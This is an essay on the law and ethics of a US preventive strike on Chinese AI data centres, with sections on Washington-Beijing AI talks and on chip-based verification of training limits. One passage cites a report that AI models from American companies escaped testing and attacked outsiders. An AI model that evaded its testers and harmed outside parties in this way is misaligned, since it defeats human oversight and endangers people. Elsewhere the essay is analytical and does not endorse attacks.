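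The knowledge of China's engineers would be the hardest thing to destroy. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but Iran still has people who can enrich uranium. AI knowledge is easier to preserve than a stock of uranium, which can only be in one place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copies of China's open-weight models already exist worldwide. For a year or two, an attack could greatly reduce the number of copies China can run, but most of what China would need to train the next model would survive.

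## What law and just-war ethics say about attacking first

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, with even the United States voting in favour. An American strike on Chinese data centres to stop AGI would meet the same objection, because China would not have attacked anyone.

### The ban on force and the *Caroline* test

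Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but China has a veto there. Article 51 also lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

The ban on threatening force creates a difficulty for MAIM. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it in the same circumstances would be. If bombing a Chinese lab would be illegal, so would publicly threatening to bomb it. CNAS's scenario exercise is not a threat in this sense, because governments may plan privately for attacks that would be illegal to carry out.

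Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and say it must. The United States, Britain and many other states hold that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. They usually trace this right to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship, and at least one American died. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that it had used no more force than that need required.

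A Chinese lab close to AGI would not meet this standard, because no attack would be on its way and the United States could still try export controls, stronger defences and negotiation.

### Wider American readings

President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 argued that the old test was out of date because terrorists with chemical or nuclear weapons, unlike armies massing at a border, may give no warning. It said the United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The strategy called this pre-emption, although much of it was prevention. The next year the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. A UN panel answered in 2004 that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing every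 state to do so.

The Obama administration loosened the idea of imminence in a different way. Its 2016 report on the legal basis for American military operations listed five things to consider, which give different answers for different Chinese projects:

| Consideration | A Chinese lab close to AGI | A Chinese AI system under orders to disable American missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy of the threat | Possibly grave, several steps away | Grave and immediate |
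| Probability of an attack | Unknown | High |
| Part of a pattern of armed activity | No | Possibly |
| Likely scale of the harm | Anything from slight to national defeat | Potentially catastrophic |
| Other chances to act effectively | Probably several | Perhaps none |

A strike on the machines running the attack on missile-warning systems could be lawful if nothing milder would stop the attack. The only argument for striking the lab close to AGI is the scale of the harm it could cause.

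The United States stretched the right of self-defence again in June 2025, when it told the Security Council that it had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in collective self-defence with Israel. A war was at least already under way, though Israel had begun it nine days earlier. A state that attacked China in peacetime could not even point to an existing war.

### If waiting would make defence impossible

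The best legal argument for acting early is that AI could leave no time between warning and defeat. Suppose a finished Chinese system could blind American early warning and cut the networks that carry launch orders within an hour, and that Beijing has not decided to attack while engineers are still building it. Once the system was finished, Beijing could decide to attack and win before American officials understood what was happening. The attack would never be both imminent and still preventable, so a right of self-defence that began only when an attack was imminent would be useless against it.

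Some lawyers accept part of this. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, was written by experts invited by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. Most of them thought a state could act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack was still some time away, but only if the other state was clearly committed to attacking. A lab's work to finish a powerful model does not show that commitment. Washington would need evidence that China's leaders had decided to attack, such as orders to the armed forces.

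Without the requirement of commitment, the argument would permit too much. Several states already have missiles that could destroy a foreign capital within half an hour, yet their rivals have no standing right to bomb them. A defender can reply that those rivals could retaliate, whereas a victim of AGI could not, but this reply depends on the doubtful claim that AI would defeat nuclear deterrence.

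Several uncertain conditions must also all hold for a strike to prevent a disarming attack. Suppose analysts see a 50% chance that the Chinese system is nearly finished, a 20% chance that such a system could disarm the United States, and a 20% chance that Beijing would then use it that way. The chance that a strike would prevent a disarming attack is then 2%. That is far from the certainty that Webster asked for, though some people might consider a 2% risk of national defeat intolerable.

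### Theft, sabotage and cyber force

International law has no general ban on spying, although nearly every country punishes it under its own laws. Stealing the weights of a Chinese model is therefore much easier to defend legally than bombing the building that holds them. The legal case for stealing them doesn't really depend on Stokes's argument that China has stolen American technology.

The *Tallinn Manual* counts a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as one. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, gave three examples in 2012: causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a town, and crashing aircraft by interfering with air traffic control. Disabling a data centre's cooling system so that thousands of chips burn out is probably a use of force. Corrupting a training run to make the model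 worse probably isn't, because it does no physical damage, though it could still be unlawful interference in China's affairs.

The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that a state may respond with force only to an armed attack, and that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. The United States has long disagreed, and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. By that standard, China could respond with force to the destruction of its chips. Some of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that Stuxnet had met even the court's stricter test.

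### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict governs what each side may attack once fighting starts, regardless of which side was wrong to start it. An illegal war remains illegal even if the state that started it attacks only military targets.

The usual definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. China has joined the protocol, and the United States has not, but it accepts much of the definition. Under that definition, an object is civilian unless its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

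A server hall that runs targeting software for the Chinese army would qualify as a military objective, but a commercial lab training a general-purpose model would not qualify just because the army might adopt the model one day. The word "purpose" in the legal definition covers intended future use, but an attacker needs evidence of the intention. William Hartung comes close to stating this rule when he objects to bombing data centres for how China "might or might not" use them. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law-of-war manual to say that commanders must presume an object is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise.

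American lawyers read the definition of a military objective more broadly than most. They include objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, and in 2015 American aircraft bombed oil tanker trucks that earned money for Islamic State. In a long war, that reading might cover a data centre whose income paid for weapons. The Global Times is too restrictive when it equates force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism, because bridges, power stations and data centres can all lose their protection if armed forces use them.

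Most large data centres have many customers, so the rule of proportionality applies to an attack on one. The attacker must not cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage it expects. If the army uses 5% of the computers in a building and hospitals use some of the rest, the technicians who would die in the attack count as civilian harm. Many lawyers would also count patients who would foreseeably die because doctors lost their records. Inconvenience, such as late parcels, does not count. The military advantage is small if the army can move its work to another site within an hour.

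Delaying Chinese AGI by a year also fits the "concrete and direct" standard poorly, because the benefit depends on a long series of later events. Attackers must take precautions to limit harm to civilians too. If destroying the chillers would shut down the data centre, destroying the whole building with the night shift inside would be unlawful.

### Who in Washington could order it

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Presidents have often ordered strikes without Congress's approval. Their lawyers argue that this is allowed when an operation serves an important national interest and is too limited to count as a war. That argument would be weaker for an attack on a nuclear power, because nobody could promise that the fighting would stay limited. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress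 within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves.

The president must approve covert action in a written finding and report it to the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary cases to only eight congressional leaders. The armed forces can conduct secret cyber operations without following this procedure, because a 2018 law classed them as traditional military activity. Cyber sabotage could therefore start with less discussion in Congress than an air strike, even though Beijing might treat the sabotage as a use of force.

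### The moral case for and against preventive war

Law can lag behind technology, so an illegal attack might still be morally right. Philosophers have long debated wars to preserve the balance of power, and an attack justified by a Chinese lead in AI would have essentially the same purpose.

Defenders of preventive war used to argue that the balance of power protected everyone's freedom and that fighting early to preserve it meant smaller losses than fighting late. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer replies that power is always shifting, so this reasoning would produce endless wars, and that a neighbour who is only growing stronger has wronged nobody. He would allow a first strike if the other state had shown an intent to injure, was actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the threatened state waited. He thought Israel met these conditions in 1967,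 when Egypt had moved its army to the border and closed a vital shipping route. A Chinese AGI project might meet the last condition, but by itself it would not meet the other two.

In 2002 Walzer treated Osirak as a case where an immediate attack was reasonable even though the threat was not imminent. It was not a very good example because, according to later evidence, inspectors and French fuel controls would probably have kept Iraq from making a bomb there.

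David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that if every state were permitted to attack potential threats, rivals would become more dangerous to each other, because each would have to fear that the other would attack first. He therefore rejects a general permission, but makes an exception for a state threatened by a rogue state, which he defines as one with a militaristic ideology, a record of violence and a growing capacity to do harm. China fits this description much less well than Saddam Hussein's Iraq did. It is building up its forces and threatens Taiwan, but it has not fought a major war since 1979.

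Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane are more willing to permit preventive force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argue that it can be right to use force early to stop massive violations of human rights, if institutions hold the attacker to account. Under their proposal, a government would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if its claims proved false. If a veto blocked the council, the government could turn to a coalition of democracies.

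Buchanan and Keohane's proposal would be a good test of an American case against China. If Japan, Germany and Australia had seen the evidence and still would not approve a strike, the president should doubt the case too. But presenting the evidence would alert China, which could move the model weights while the democracies deliberated. A review after the strike would also be difficult if American bombs had destroyed the servers that held the evidence. The proposal suits a slow-moving threat better than a sudden breakthrough, although a slower threat also leaves more time for alternatives.

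A strike on a data centre could also kill people who work there. Jeff McMahan argued in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) that someone normally becomes liable to defensive force by contributing to a wrongful threat. An electrician at a Chinese data centre has not done so, and probably neither has a researcher who expects the model to help doctors. Killing them might still be the lesser evil, but that justification requires strong evidence that it would prevent something vastly worse. Human extinction would be bad enough, if Yudkowsky is right to fear it, but the harm from a more powerful China would be much smaller.

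### Whether China could use the same argument

If a state may attack a rival's data centres when it reasonably fears that the rival's lead in AI will leave it at the rival's mercy, China could invoke that principle today, with better evidence than Washington has. American models are ahead, the last two administrations have both aimed for a large lead or outright dominance, and a Washington think tank has discussed bombing China. An American who accepts the principle seems to have to accept that a Chinese attack on American data centres such as New Carlisle or Colossus 2 would be justified.

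The proponents of MAIM expect such attacks, but their prediction does not give China a right to carry them out. Most Americans would say that China has no such right, and they would be correct, because American companies have attacked nobody by building data centres. For the same reason, the United States has no right to attack data centres in China.

The usual reply is that the two governments differ morally. China is a one-party state that has imprisoned Uyghurs on a huge scale and threatens to invade a democratic neighbour, whereas voters, courts and newspapers can restrain an American president. These are good reasons to prefer that the United States lead in AI, and to refuse to sell China the chips that would help it catch up.

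The case for trusting America with AGI is weaker when it is used to justify killing people. Political freedom at home is a poor guide to restraint abroad, and since 1979 the United States has used force in other countries far more often than China has. The case also rests partly on institutions that AGI might damage. A president who needs soldiers and officials to cooperate can be stopped when they refuse, but one who could replace them with software would be harder to stop.

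Carelessness is not a reason to target China in particular either. TechRadar points out that the models that have escaped testing and attacked outsiders came from American companies. If recklessness justified an attack, China would currently have the stronger case for one.

An American could avoid the contradiction by arguing that only a democracy may attack, and only to stop a dictatorship. But no dictatorship would accept that principle, and the UN Charter gives every state the same rights. China's government would see that the United States had bombed a rival out of fear of an AI lead, and would make its own plans on that basis.

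### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Just-war theory also requires force to be a last resort. A government must first try the alternatives that have a reasonable chance of working, but it doesn't have to try every possible alternative. The most obvious alternative to attacking China is an agreement with it.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). Economic officials then met in New York before Xi's September visit to Washington and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (*US, China agree to open AI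 incident reporting channel*, Hürriyet Daily News).

On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments had not agreed to discuss limits on systems far beyond human ability. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole field, and the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers simply to AI.

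Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to chips abroad. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but does not specify them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail the next day, saying that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

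If both governments mean it, this agreement goes well beyond the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. But neither put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. A general who approves a thousand computer-selected targets in an hour is "involved" but has little control over the decisions.

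A more basic problem with the incident channel is that Washington may have little to pass on. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American companies have no specific federal duty to report AI safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. They put CAISI's annual budget at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Beijing has more power over its companies, but it divides the supervision of AI among several ministries and agencies. Each government could fix its own problems without an agreement with the other.

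As of December 2026, the talks have produced a dialogue, a promised channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI. These could keep an accident from turning into a war. None of them limits what either country may build, so they wouldn't stop a Chinese lead. A supporter of strikes could fairly say that diplomacy has so far not addressed the main problem.

But Washington has not seriously tried diplomacy that would address it. At the Shenzhen meeting of Pacific leaders, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's offer may be insincere, since a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. But until Washington tests the offer by proposing limits that bind both sides, it cannot claim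 that force is the last resort.

### How a limit could be checked

Any such limit would need verification, since each government would suspect the other of cheating. The most developed proposals count chips and check how they are used. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a system in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. Developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, compare the fingerprints with the records and rerun small parts of the training to verify the records.

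The sample can be small. If a country secretly used a share *f* of its registered chips for forbidden training, and every such chip kept evidence of it, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* would be

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the chips are involved, a random sample of 100 has an over 99% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. The method fails for chips that inspectors don't know about. Past smuggling shows how hard it would be to register every chip, and chips already in use may lack the necessary hardware.

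A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 is meant to leave less room for hidden chips. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations and put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the forbidden size, so one small hidden cluster would be of little use. But the limit is far below the size of current leading runs, so the treaty would end frontier development in both countries. It would also need inspectors inside some of the world's most secret and valuable buildings.

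Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time. A more modest deal has a precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even though they have fought each other in that time. The United States and China could make the same promise about listed data centres. Both would probably leave secret sites off the list, and the promise would not slow either country's AI. But it would give companies less reason to rush or hide their work for fear of attack, and Beijing might accept it sooner than a limit on computing because neither side would have to give up any chips.
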